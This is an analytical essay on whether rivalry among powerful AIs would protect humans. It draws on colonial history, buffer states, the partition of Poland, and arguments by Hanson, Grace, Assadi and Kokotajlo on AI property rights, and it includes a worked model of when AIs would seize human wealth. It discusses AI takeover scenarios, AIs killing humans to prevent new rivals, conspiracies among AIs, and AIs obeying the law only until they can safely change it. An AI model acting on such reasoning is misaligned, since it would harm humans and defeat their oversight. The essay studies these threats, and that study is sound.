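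The argument assumes that many AIs want power and that the same obstacles hold them all back. If each one faced different safeguards, the first escape would not free the rest. The first AI to act might also fail and alert people, or another AI might report it in return for a reward, as Brin hopes. But if human control failed everywhere at once, the situation would resemble Antarctic whaling, because each AI would expect another to soon take whatever it left alone.

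If AIs are short of machines, they might conscript people or compete for them as workers or soldiers. People could benefit from that competition for a time since, unlike working horses, they can ask for wages. The danger comes when machines arrive that can do their work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work. This decline involved no conflict with the horses, because farmers stopped breeding animals they no longer needed.

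A refuge for people would have to be a place that each AI kept the others out of and did not use itself, and it would have to contain what people need. Cranes can live in the Korean Demilitarized Zone because they find their food there. Most of the world's roughly eight billion people depend on food, fuel and medicine from far away, so such a refuge might save some people but could hardly save most.

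### Where humans differ from animals

Humans can speak to the rivals around them, which none of the animals could do. This bears mainly on premise 2, that humans would have no weight. People could tell one AI that another was breaking an agreement, whereas whales could not report the Soviet fleets. People could also set conditions for their help, which ants cannot do with humans. Speech also bears on premise 4, because people could take part in discussions about the rules. It does not guarantee safety, as colonized peoples discovered, and it creates a risk that animals do not face, because a persuasive AI can talk people into giving up what they have.

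Humans also own property, which bears on premise 4, that the AIs' rules need not cover humans. Neither the elephants of Gorongosa nor the whales owned the places they lived in. If AIs took over their rules from human law, those rules would at first recognize people as the owners of almost everything, and the AIs would have to change them to leave people out. Owners would also have a reason to limit the kind of race that emptied the oceans. But ownership would do less to protect things that nobody owns now, such as the air in Critch's story.

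People already run the courts, governments and companies in which AIs would begin to compete. This weakens premise 2 as long as officials can cut off an AI's power or refuse it a licence, and premise 4 as long as human courts apply the rules. Animals in African parks relied on institutions that others ran, and could not keep the rangers at work when war came. People can try to keep their own institutions going, but they may fail. War has repeatedly weakened institutions that people were trying to preserve, and a conflict between AIs could do the same.

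The greatest difference is that people build the AIs. Elephants had no influence on what humans came to want, but developers choose how to train an AI and can try to make it care about people. If they succeeded, premise 3, that no rival would value humans enough to protect them, could be false, although Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers know how. People could also affect the contest by adding a new rival or refusing to repair an old one. A. Nobody concludes that the ability to build AIs would put people in danger, because an AI that had destroyed its rivals would want to kill humans so that they could not make another. Humans have hardly ever had this motive for killing animals, and the AI would have it only while people could still build a serious competitor. Once AIs design their own successors, people will be less of a threat to them, but will also have lost their best chance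 to influence what the AIs want.

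## Weak peoples and small states between rival powers

The peoples Europeans colonized could bargain, sign treaties and fight, so they are a closer comparison for humans among AIs than animals are. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew the comparison in a 2019 comment on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Wei Dai thought that AIs might cooperate far more easily than people can, for example by merging into one agent whose goals are a compromise between theirs. Such AIs would not need laws to keep the peace, so Hanson's hope that the robots' law would protect human retirees would probably fail.

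Kokotajlo imagines a Native American prophet who reasons as Hanson does. The prophet tells his people that the Europeans must have some way of keeping the peace among themselves, and that they can benefit from it too if they register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the same balance of power. Kokotajlo thinks the prophet would have been "disastrously wrong", because the Europeans fought each other constantly and still divided much of the world between them more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo expects AIs to do the same to humans, even if they have different designs and owners and are told to compete.

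His examples from China support his argument. Britain and France, enemies for centuries, fought the Second Opium War on the same side. Eight powers sent troops against the Boxer uprising in 1900, including Russia and Japan, which went to war with each other four years later.

But the prophet's advice was not foolish. Some peoples did follow something like it, and a few of them did well for decades.

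### Two peoples the rivals had reason to spare

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a league of five and later six nations in what is now upstate New York. They had fewer than 3,000 fighters, but they lived between French Canada and the English colonies and controlled some of the best routes to the furs of the Great Lakes. In the 1690s they fought France as allies of the English. French expeditions burned their towns and crops. In 1697 England made peace with France and left the Haudenosaunee to fight on.

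The Iroquois league changed its policy in the summer of 1701. One delegation went to Montreal and promised to stay neutral in future wars between France and England. Another went to Albany, renewed the league's friendship with the English, and gave the English king a deed to western hunting grounds that the league no longer really controlled.

This worked fairly well for about fifty years. Each empire wanted Haudenosaunee warriors but could accept the other not having them, so both gave guns, cloth and trade in return for neutrality. The arrangement lasted only as long as neither empire was winning. In 1759, with Britain ahead, hundreds of Haudenosaunee helped it capture Fort Niagara, and in 1763 France gave up Canada. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut the gifts and restricted gunpowder because he saw no need to give gifts to people who had nobody else to turn to.

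Amherst had underestimated them. Many Seneca, the westernmost nation of the league, joined an uprising in 1763 that helped persuade Britain to resume the gifts and forbid settlement west of the Appalachians. So the league still had some influence without the French. The next rivalry, between Britain and its rebellious colonies, harmed it much more. Its nations took different sides, and in 1779 an American army burned about forty of their towns. In the peace of 1783, Britain ceded its allies' land to the United States without providing for them.

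Siam, now Thailand, lay between the British in Burma and Malaya and the French in Indochina. King Mongkut wrote that his country had to choose between swimming upriver to befriend a crocodile and swimming out to sea to hang on to a whale. Siam could offer rice, teak and a market. In an 1855 treaty, it limited duties on British imports to 3 percent and gave up the right to try British subjects in its own courts. Its location was also useful to the two empires, which preferred not to share a border.

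That preference did not save all of Siam. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Britain advised the Siamese to give in. Siam surrendered its claims to the land east of the Mekong, which makes up most of present-day Laos. In 1896 Britain and France promised each other not to send troops into the central valley around Bangkok. Siam was not a party to the agreement. It kept its king and its heartland but continued to cede outlying territory until 1909.

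Much of that territory consisted of Lao, Khmer and Malay states that had paid tribute to Bangkok, so smaller peoples bore many of the losses that came with Siam's survival. The Siamese government's own reforms also helped the country survive. Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn built up ministries, railways and an army, and hired advisers from several countries so that none would dominate. Europeans had fewer excuses to intervene in a country that kept order and paid its debts.

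### Division by agreement

Poland also lay between rival powers, and it did not survive. In 1770 the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of the largest countries in Europe, with good farmland and a valuable river trade. Russia was defeating the Ottoman Empire, and Austria threatened war to stop Russia from growing so much stronger. Frederick the Great of Prussia proposed that all three take land from Poland instead, so that each could expand without falling behind the others. In the first partition, in 1772, they took nearly a third of Poland's territory to preserve the balance of power among themselves.

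The neighbours had also worked to keep Poland weak. Any one member of its parliament could block legislation, and Russia and Prussia had agreed by treaty to preserve this rule. The Poles tried to play one rival against another by allying with Prussia in 1790, then adopted a constitution that abolished the veto. Russia invaded in 1792, and Prussia refused to help and took a share of the land the following year. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had taken all of Poland's land. Poland became independent again only in 1918, after all three empires had collapsed.

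African rulers had land, ivory, rubber and palm oil. They could also sell their signatures on treaties, but only while Europeans disputed each other's claims to African territory. A European government usually supported its claim by showing the others a treaty with the local ruler. Agents of King Leopold II of Belgium collected hundreds of such treaties around the Congo.

At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments agreed on how to make new claims to the African coast. A claimant had to notify the others and maintain some authority there. No African ruler took part. The powers drew most of the borders over the next few decades, usually in treaties between two of them, and not at the conference itself, as is often assumed. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent.

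Skilled bargaining could not make up for the loss of alternative buyers. Jaja, king of the trading state of Opobo in the Niger Delta, got the free-trade clause removed from his 1884 treaty with Britain and kept control of the local palm oil trade. In 1887 a British official invited him to talks, threatened to bombard his town, and sent him into exile. By then, Britain's rivals had accepted its claim to that coast.

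Ethiopia shows what a weak state could achieve with better timing and more soldiers. Emperor Menelik acquired rifles from Italy, France and Russia, and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. He got the weapons because the European powers were rivals, but his army still had to win the battle. Ten years later Britain, France and Italy agreed on their respective interests in Ethiopia without consulting him. Italy conquered the country in 1936, and neither Britain nor France fought to prevent it.

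Conquerors can succeed even while fighting each other. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo points out that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico after defeating a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and that the Spaniards in Peru fought a civil war during their conquest. Divisions among Mexico's own peoples decided the war there. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault on the Aztec capital, alongside at least 80,000 local allies who resented Aztec rule.

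Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler did the reverse and prevailed by exploiting the Spaniards' quarrels. He suggests that the conquistadors had more experience of this kind of diplomacy, though he warns that he is not a historian and thinks this is only part of the answer. One Inca ruler, Manco Inca, did take in Spaniards from the losing side of their civil war, but they murdered him, apparently hoping to earn a pardon.

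People are at least as divided as the Mexicans were. An AI might recruit humans against other humans more easily than humans could recruit AIs against other AIs.

### How often buffer states die

Cases can be chosen to suit an argument, so statistical evidence helps. In *State Death in the International System*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2004) used statistics to study the survival of buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival may prefer the buffer to stay independent, but fears that the other will conquer it and gain an advantage. Neither can make a believable promise to leave the buffer alone, so each has a reason to move first. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot bind itself to keep its word later. There is no such race to conquer a state with only one strong neighbour.

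Fazal used event history analysis, which estimates how different conditions change the chance that a state that has survived so far will die in a given period. After controlling for each state's power and alliances, she found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states. Power was weakly linked to survival, and violent state death almost stopped after 1945.

According to Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of study notes on the article, Fazal counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. She included countries with at least 500,000 people and diplomatic recognition, and identified rivals from an existing list of long-running rivalries. Of 202 states since 1816, 50 died, 35 of them violently. In any given year, a buffer state was about 2.4 times as likely as another state to die violently, and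 about 3.1 times as likely to die by any means. The notes are second-hand, so the exact numbers need some caution, but they agree with the article's summary of its results.

These findings are harder to reconcile with the hopeful view than the African wildlife data are, because Fazal compared states between two rivals with other states, and those between rivals fared worse. The findings share one limit with the wildlife data, since all of her states existed in a world of many powers.

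The destruction of a state is also much less severe than the death of its people. Most Poles survived the partitions, and many went on farming the same land. They had mostly lost power. A similar outcome for humans would be bad if the aim is to keep them in control, but it would be far from extinction.

Fazal's list leaves out many of the weakest parties, including the Haudenosaunee and most of the African kingdoms that Europe absorbed. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, uses a broader definition that includes groups that govern a population and territory without diplomatic recognition. He too finds no relation between a state's strength and its death. This does not show that strength won't matter between humans and AIs. Humans ran all of these states, so neither study could measure the effect of a gap as wide as the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

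The change after 1945 is the most encouraging finding. In her later book, *State Death*, Fazal attributes it to a norm against conquest that the United States imposed on others, and she warns that conquest may become common again if American power or preferences change. Other possible explanations include the stability of the Cold War and the rising cost of occupying a country. If Fazal is right, weak states became safer because the strongest state wanted a rule that covered them, and a balance between rivals would not have been enough. A world of rival AI systems would lack this protection if it had no such dominant power, or had one that did not care about the rule.

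### How much conquerors took

Guive Assadi reads colonial history more hopefully. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), he argues that rival AIs would have their own reasons to respect human property, and that people exaggerate how much conquerors took. The British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors took everything. He thinks losses tended to be greater where the gap between the two sides was wider, and that the clearest case of total loss, in Tasmania, involved an extreme gap.

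Assadi is right about the Indian princes. At independence in 1947 there were more than 500 princely states, covering around two-fifths of the subcontinent. But rivalry explains little of their survival. France had stopped being a serious competitor in India long before, and in 1798 the British had made the Nizam of Hyderabad, one of the greatest princes, dismiss his French-led troops. In the 1840s and 1850s Britain annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. It renounced further annexations after the rebellion of 1857, in which many princes had stayed loyal and proved useful. The princes kept their palaces and revenues by giving up control of foreign policy and accepting British supervision.

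Ordinary Indians also kept some property, and millions of them still died in the famines of the 1870s. A conqueror can respect property law and still leave people unable to buy food. A human who owned a house and a little land might be no safer than an Indian labourer was if AIs bid up the price of everything else.

Mexico provides evidence for both sides. Charles Gibson's 1952 history, *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century*, describes how the Spaniards' most important native ally kept its own government and won special privileges from the Spanish crown, although settlers and officials eroded many of them. Kokotajlo's claim that the Spaniards betrayed their native allies and broke their treaties is therefore too sweeping for Tlaxcala. Native towns elsewhere in Mexico also held land and sued Spaniards in court. Yet by most estimates the native population of central Mexico fell by more than three-quarters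 within a century, largely because of epidemics. The Spaniards did not intend most of those deaths and could not have prevented them by respecting every native property right.

The Cherokee are harder for Assadi to explain. He argues that Thomas Jefferson's policy of encouraging them to farm was working well, and that Andrew Jackson abandoned it partly out of racism and partly because the government could not keep settlers off Cherokee land. He also thinks removing the Cherokee was a mistake even for the United States, because it made other nations less willing to negotiate. Jefferson was closer to Jackson than this suggests. In 1802 his administration promised Georgia that it would end Indian ownership of land in the state, and in 1803 he wrote privately that debts to government trading posts would push Indians to sell their land.

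By the late 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and commercial farms. They took their case to the US Supreme Court and won in 1832. Georgia gave their land away by lottery anyway, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of them west on a journey that killed thousands. They were closely involved in the American economy and used American courts, the conditions that Assadi expects to protect humans among AIs. They no longer had a rival power to turn to, since Britain made peace with the United States in 1815 and Spain gave up Florida soon afterwards.

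The colonization of Tasmania was terrible for its Aboriginal people, but Assadi's account of it needs correcting. He writes that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, but Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that they fought a determined war and then negotiated its end with George Augustus Robinson, the governor's envoy. In 1846, survivors whom the colony had sent to Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, reminding her that they had given up their country under an agreement and had kept their side of it. Most of those sent there had died by then, many of them from lung diseases. Assadi also writes that the Tasmanians died out, but thousands of people descend from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on nearby islands.

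The corrected account is less encouraging for weak peoples, because the Tasmanians could negotiate and this did not save them. Rivalry between Britain and France did not help them either. Britain settled Tasmania in 1803 partly to stop France from claiming it, the kind of race that Fazal describes.

### When rivalry helped the weak

Rivalry helped the Haudenosaunee because each empire wanted their warriors, and neither could get them by capturing land or make them fight well against their will. It helped Siam because Britain and France, which could probably have divided the country, preferred to keep it as a buffer between them. In both cases, the protection would have ended if one rival had won or the two had found a better bargain with each other. Ethiopia needed both several sellers of rifles and an army that could use them.

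AIs might at first compete for humans' help, as rival powers did for that of the Haudenosaunee, as long as people ran the power stations and granted licences. Humans could lose this advantage even before machines could do the work, if an AI took over the power stations or if each AI found enough people willing to help it, as Cortés found allies in Mexico.

Siam was protected partly because it lay between rival powers. Two AIs might likewise leave a region to humans, however far behind the humans were, to avoid having to watch a common border. But Poland was also a buffer, and its neighbours found it easier to divide the land than to trust each other to leave it alone. AIs that were good at making agreements could divide human territory more precisely than Frederick the Great did. If they could also monitor each other closely, they might not need a buffer at all.

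The Haudenosaunee also understood the rivalry between the empires. Their diplomats had dealt with both for generations, knew roughly what each could afford to pay, and could tell when one was losing. Even so, they misjudged some of the results. Humans among far more capable AIs might not know whether two AIs were still rivals, and would have to rely on the AIs for much of their information.

Siam and Ethiopia used the time that rivalry gave them to adopt foreign weapons and methods. Kokotajlo imagines a people who cannot do this. His Atlantis is an island that in 1500 has ancient Greek technology and cliffs no army can climb, so Europeans can come only as traders, craftsmen, servants and slaves. Atlantean law forbids anyone to learn a foreign language or understand European ideas, which represents how humans would be unable to keep up with AIs. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans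 a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in control.

One reader objected to such comparisons because people build AIs, unlike foreign settlers. Kokotajlo agreed that this is a huge advantage, but only if people use it to give AIs the right goals or to limit their abilities. The story also treats the Europeans as a single group. If they were bitterly divided, an Atlantean could hire French guards to watch his English servants, which might well keep him safe for some years. But he would not understand either language, so he would have to rely on the guards to tell him what the servants were planning.

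## Whether rivals' need for law would cover human property

Most of the peoples in these comparisons were not covered by the law their conquerors used among themselves. Robin Hanson, the economist who pictures humans as retirees among robots, thinks humans could be covered by the law AIs use among themselves. Rival AIs would need some way to settle disputes without fighting. If the AIs dealt with humans through the same courts and property rules, he argues, they could not rob humans without weakening rules they needed themselves. This challenges premise 4, that the rivals' rules need not cover humans.

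The argument requires AIs to fear each other, since an AI without rivals would lose nothing by breaking the law. They would not have to like people or have any use for human work.

### From short people to retirees

Hanson began with uploads, computer models of particular human brains that behave as the originals did. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he expected uploads to be so cheap to copy that their numbers would grow rapidly and their wages would fall towards the cost of running them. Humans could stop working and still grow richer if they owned enough shares and land and had lent the uploads the money for their hardware. But the uploads would then do most of the work and owe humans large debts, so he had to explain why they would not refuse to pay.

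Hanson answered that short people could revolt tonight and kill all the tall people, but they don't, partly because blond people might be next and nobody knows where it would end, and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence, he argued, is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between slaves and their owners. He therefore advised people to let uploads live and work among them and trade with them through ordinary institutions. Banishing uploads to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property might provoke the revolt that people feared. In a footnote he applied the same reasoning to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

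That footnote extends the argument from uploads to AIs, which is a large step. Uploads would start with human feelings, and some would have human friends and relatives. AIs might have neither, in which case they would lack one of the two reasons short people have for sparing tall ones.

Hanson's 2009 blog post *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* returns to the argument with robots in place of uploads and retirees in place of tall people. Everyone else could agree to kill the retirees and share out their savings, but the retirees would have to own enough to justify the expense of organizing it. Doing it once would make it easier to do again, and everyone would have more reason to fear the next round. Retirees also have ties throughout society, so they would hear of the plan early and could retaliate against the planners or suggest another group to rob instead. Hanson sees no more reason for robots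 to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate everyone over 100, as long as the robots gain power gradually, stay integrated and respect the law at each step.

Workers have a reason to respect retirees' property because nearly all of them expect to grow old, and a precedent for robbing the retired could later be used against them. AIs would not have this reason to respect human property, since no AI expects to become human.

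Integration is also a weaker protection than Hanson suggests. German Jews were well integrated in 1933, and Rwanda's Tutsi shared a language, churches and villages with their Hutu neighbours and often married them, but integration did not save either group from genocide. Guive Assadi, whose hopeful reading of colonial history shares much with Hanson's view, thinks wars of extermination typically result either from irrational ideology, as in the Holocaust, or from the wish to keep a deterrent believable by using it, as in one account he cites of the Rwandan genocide. An AI calmly pursuing its goals might not have an irrational ideology. AIs could still want to keep a deterrent believable, though Assadi sees no reason why the two sides would be AIs and humans.

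The day before his post on retirees, Hanson compared living among robots to moving abroad. People who had to leave their country would look for one where others valued their skills, goods were cheap and theft was rare, and would hardly consult a survey of the inhabitants' moral opinions. Someone choosing a country to retire in could stop worrying about skills, and would mainly want the locals to respect foreigners' property. Hanson thinks humans will eventually be in the retiree's position. At a workshop shortly before the post, most of about two dozen experts had said that it was very important for robots to have the right values. Hanson would put more effort into giving robots and humans a law that both accept, and he expects people's savings to buy them a comfortable place at the edge of the robots' world.

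A pensioner choosing between Portugal and Thailand can look up how each has treated foreigners, and can leave if a new government turns hostile. Humans could do neither, because they would have to choose before the AIs' society existed and would have nowhere else to go. Shared institutions can also fail a minority suddenly. Most of Uganda's Asians had lived under the same courts as other Ugandans, many since birth, but in 1972 Idi Amin ordered them to leave within 90 days, and the government took over their businesses.

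Hanson's preference for law is easier to defend as a claim about what people can check. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that modern peace between strangers depends much more on binding commitments and monitoring than on empathy or similarity. Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, compares AIs with companies. She argues that it is hard to find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and virtually impossible to find out whether its decisions about those breaks best serve everyone's values. An owner will notice if an AI takes their house. But people can only check whether AIs are obeying the law now, and AIs that meant to obey it only until they could safely change it would also pass that check.

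### Why the strong might side with the victim

Grace at first doubted that law would protect humans once AIs became much more powerful. She changed her mind somewhat after working out what keeps law in force.

A simple calculation suggests that AIs would rob humans, but Grace objects that it covers only one robber and one victim, and that applying it to a society of many requires assuming the society would work the same way. In the calculation, a strong creature gains by robbing a weak one if the property is worth more than the resources used to steal it plus whatever the victim would have produced with it. AIs would therefore gain by robbing humans once they could use land and machines far better than people can.

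In a group without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. The fighting leaves the group poorer overall, but it continues because whoever is strongest at the moment gains from it. Grace describes law as a way to stop this, in which a very large part of the group promises in advance to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. An AI that attacked a human would then have to fight all the AIs that had made the promise, so the human's own weakness would hardly matter.

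The promise fails if most of the powerful change their minds together. Grace thinks this would be hard to arrange. The organizers would have to win over a majority before anyone loyal to the law found out. Each AI they approached could report them, and might be punished for keeping quiet. As the conspiracy grew, it would be more likely to be exposed, and the response would probably be more severe.

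Even AIs that could safely join a majority in seizing the property of the group's weakest members might refuse, because they would then belong to a smaller group that had just shown it could do this. Each would expect the others to join the next seizure, which would make it easier to organize. Some AIs might be confident of always being on the winning side, but every AI that fears becoming a victim makes it harder for the organizers to assemble the majority they need.

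English history partly supports the idea that one seizure of property leads to another. Henry VIII closed about 800 monasteries and other religious houses between 1536 and 1540 and took their property. In 1547 his son's government took the property of the chantries, which paid priests to pray for the dead. But most landowners did not have their property taken, and many benefited by buying monastery land from the Crown. Fear of a second seizure would deter the AIs that Grace imagines from the first only if they worried more than those landowners did.

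Her argument also depends on there being many independent parties. She notes that three agents who together were as powerful as everyone else combined could organize a takeover much more easily than millions of people could. A wide gap in power between AIs and humans is less of a problem, in her view, because the law's strength comes from the powerful members, and there may be many of them.

Counting the powerful members is difficult when minds can be copied. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill nearly every kind of job. If each upload's copies acted together, only a few dozen parties would have to agree before breaking the law, even in a world with billions of workers. Similarly, only a few parties would have to agree if most AIs were copies of a few companies' models and each model's copies shared one aim.

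### Alaska and revolutionary Russia

Assadi uses Alaska as an example in *The case for AI property rights*. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily beat them in a war. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they leave Alaska alone is that taking everything would destroy trust in property and bring economic catastrophe. People elsewhere would fear for their own belongings and have less reason to work or invest.

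Alaska is an easy case, though. Dividing $1 trillion among all other Americans would give each a one-time gain of about $3,000. American households own well over $150 trillion, so even a slight loss of confidence in property rights would cost them more than they gained. The example does not show what other Americans would do if Alaskans owned half the country.

Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921, as evidence of what happens when a government takes nearly everything. The Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. Leon Trotsky later recalled Lenin predicting that within half a year the Bolsheviks would have the greatest state in the world. Assadi told Filan (2026) in *48*, an episode of the AI podcast AXRP, that industrial output fell by about 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds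 and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Within a few years Lenin had given up trying to abolish property.

Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, after more than three years of world war, so the seizures did not cause all of this. They probably caused much of the damage to farming, since a peasant who expects soldiers to take his surplus has little reason to grow one. But humans who lived off their investments would not be working as the peasants were, and an AI government could take their shares and land without touching the property of anyone who produced anything. Uganda's economy suffered badly after 1972 largely because the Asians had run so much of its trade, and losing owners who did no work would not cause that kind of disruption.

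Filan put a version of this objection to Assadi. Property is useful because it lets people who do useful work coordinate and invest. If humans do no useful work, AIs might take the property of everyone who produces nothing, and those who still produce something would have no reason to worry. Assadi replied that AIs will become obsolete too. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, the weakest only a little better than humans. One day newer models will do the weakest kind's work more cheaply, leaving it with only its savings. It would then be in the position humans are in now, so it should not help establish a rule that allows taking property from those who are no longer useful.

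This reply partly restores Hanson's comparison with retirees, because an AI may well expect to be superseded, even though it will never be human. It depends on AI progress continuing after humans have dropped out of the economy, and on AIs caring what happens to them once they are superseded. An AI that owners could keep upgrading might never become obsolete. Assadi suggests that people could then be upgraded too, but Filan thinks this would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade and nobody designed the human brain.

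Even if the strongest AIs had no fear of becoming obsolete, Assadi thinks they might be afraid of alarming the AIs that work for them. If the strongest AIs robbed humans, weaker ones might conclude that they were next and demand higher wages or stop work, which he calls a general strike. Filan answered that the strong AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the vacated computers. That makes conquest more tempting for AIs than for humans, who cannot fill the land they seize with copies of themselves. Assadi pointed out that computers are much easier to wreck than land, so weak AIs that expected an attack could wreck theirs first. He also doubts that the strongest AI would want to do every simple, repetitive job itself, since a small model can do those jobs with less computing power. If so, the attackers would soon have to replace the workers they had killed.

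Filan also worries that property rights are hard to repair once broken. He imagines many AIs, each with a half-percent chance of trying to seize something. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one AI tries is about 10 percent with 20 AIs and 39 percent with 100. So having more rivals makes a conspiracy harder to complete but an attempt more likely. Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was possible and somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police each other to prevent it.

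Assadi does not claim that the law would make humans safe. He uses the argument to support giving AIs property rights, which Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also support in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, on somewhat different grounds. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent with those rights, and perhaps twice that without them. Much of that risk comes from the chance that one AI rapidly becomes so capable that it needs nobody else, which would end the rivalry. He also expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property.

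### How much fear would be enough

A worked example, which does not come from Hanson, Grace or Assadi, shows how strong the fear of being next would have to be. Suppose 100 equally rich AIs own everything except a share *h*, which belongs to humans. The AIs decide together whether to seize it. If they do, the loss of confidence makes AIs invest less and spend more on guarding what they have, which destroys a fraction *d* of all wealth. Each AI then faces a chance *q* of losing everything in a later seizure, and the survivors divide what the losers owned.

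If total wealth is 1,000 and humans hold 10 percent, each of 100 AIs starts with 9. If seizing the human share destroys 5 percent of all wealth, the AIs are left with 950, or 9.5 each. If *q* is 10 percent, ten of them later lose everything and the other 90 end up with about 10.6 each. An AI that cannot tell which group it will be in still expects 9.5 on average, because the later seizures move wealth among the AIs without changing the total.

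A risk-neutral AI, one that cares only about its average result, would therefore rob humans, because 9.5 is more than 9. Raising *q* would not deter it. Risk-neutral AIs spare humans only if *d* is greater than *h*, meaning that the damage to confidence would exceed the value of what humans own.

A risk-averse AI minds a large loss more than it values an equally large gain. A simple way to represent this is to value the AI's wealth at its square root, so that four times the wealth is worth only twice as much to it. If the AIs spare humans, each gets the square root of 9, which is 3. If the AIs rob humans, each has a 90 percent chance of getting the square root of 10.6 and a 10 percent chance of getting nothing, which averages about 2.92, so these AIs spare humans. In general, they spare humans when (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) is less than 1 − *h*.

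With *d* fixed at 5 percent, the results are:

| Human share (*h*) | Risk-neutral AIs | AIs with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Spare humans | Spare humans even if *q* is zero |
| 10% | Rob humans, whatever *q* is | Spare humans if *q* is above about 5.3% |
| 60% | Rob humans, whatever *q* is | Spare humans if *q* is above about 58% |

The fear of being next, which is central to the arguments of Hanson, Grace and Assadi, does not restrain a risk-neutral AI here, but it can if later seizures are wasteful. Suppose weak AIs wreck their computers when attacked, as Assadi suggests they might, and each later seizure destroys half of what it was meant to capture. Risk-neutral AIs would then leave a human share of 10 percent alone if *q* were above about 10.5 percent, but no value of *q* would protect a share of 60 percent.

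It is hard to predict whether AIs would be averse to risk. In another footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson guesses that evolution would make uploads roughly risk-neutral over the long term, because the lineages with the highest average returns would come to own most of the wealth. The risk-neutral column would then apply. But he thinks the same uploads would be cautious about short, independent gambles, treating each doubling of their wealth as worth about the same. An AI that valued wealth this way would regard losing everything as infinitely bad, so even a tiny *q* would deter it. A lineage with copies in many places might lose only some of them in a seizure, so it would have less reason for caution.

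A small human share is safer than a large one in this example, because deterring AIs from seizing a larger share takes a higher *q*. Humans now own nearly everything. If AIs could seize a human share of 90 percent, *q* would have to be almost 90 percent to deter even the cautious ones. The law would protect people best once their share was small, when they would also have little influence over what the AIs did.

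A small share is safe only if *d* stays at 5 percent however little the AIs take. If the damage were always half the value of what they seized, *d* would always be less than *h*, and risk-neutral AIs would rob humans whatever the size of their share. So the breach itself must frighten AIs, even when it involves only 1 percent of the world's wealth. Assadi thinks it would, but *d* and *q* could both be negligible if AIs saw humans as a special case.

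AIs would also have to see the danger in time. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor known for the lines about staying silent while the Nazis came for one group after another. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. By the time he learned that a government may not stop at its first victims, it had already moved on to others. AIs might foresee this better than he did, but if they did not, they could greatly underestimate *q* when deciding whether to rob humans.

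The example leaves out human resistance. Assadi observes that insurgents have often made conquest expensive for much stronger armies. Filan adds that the more valuable the AIs' property becomes, the more damage people could do by destroying it. AIs with much better security might prevent such attacks. Resistance could also backfire, and Assadi is not at all optimistic about humans who take up terrorism against AIs.

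Real AIs would not be equally strong either. The strongest would face a much lower *q* than the average and could expect to gain much of what the others lost, so they might want to start a series of seizures that most AIs would fear. Whether they could start one would depend on how many others they needed to persuade.

AIs might also want things other than wealth. An AI could give up a profitable economy to stop people from building another competitor, while one that enjoyed human company might protect people at a loss.

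### How much depends on human nature

Grace doubts that fear and the difficulty of conspiracy explain all of the law's present stability. She suspects most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even if they could do it safely and everything would return to normal afterwards. If so, the fact that nobody plunders the elderly or the left-handed is poor evidence for the strength of the law. Sociopaths are not a good test of the law's strength, because they live among people who feel empathy and might behave differently in a society made up entirely of sociopaths.

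She thinks it would be more informative to look at groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression is that people often treat these groups terribly, though usually much better than they would without law. She admits she has not studied the question closely.

Of these, the dead are the most like humans who own property and do no work. Courts carry out their wills even though the dead can't complain or fight back. But their heirs can sue, and living people want their own wills to be respected one day. English and American courts also long refused to let people tie up property for more than about a lifetime and 21 years after their death, because the living wanted to use it. AIs might similarly respect human property for centuries but gradually narrow what its owners could do with it, without a seizure that would alarm other AIs.

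People may also keep the law because they copy those around them. Grace thinks this mostly protects existing arrangements, since few people want to be the first to join a plot. But once enough people have switched sides, conformity makes the rest switch faster. She cannot tell whether AIs would be more or less conformist than people. If other AIs had excellent judgement, an AI would have good reason to copy them, including when they started to abandon the law.

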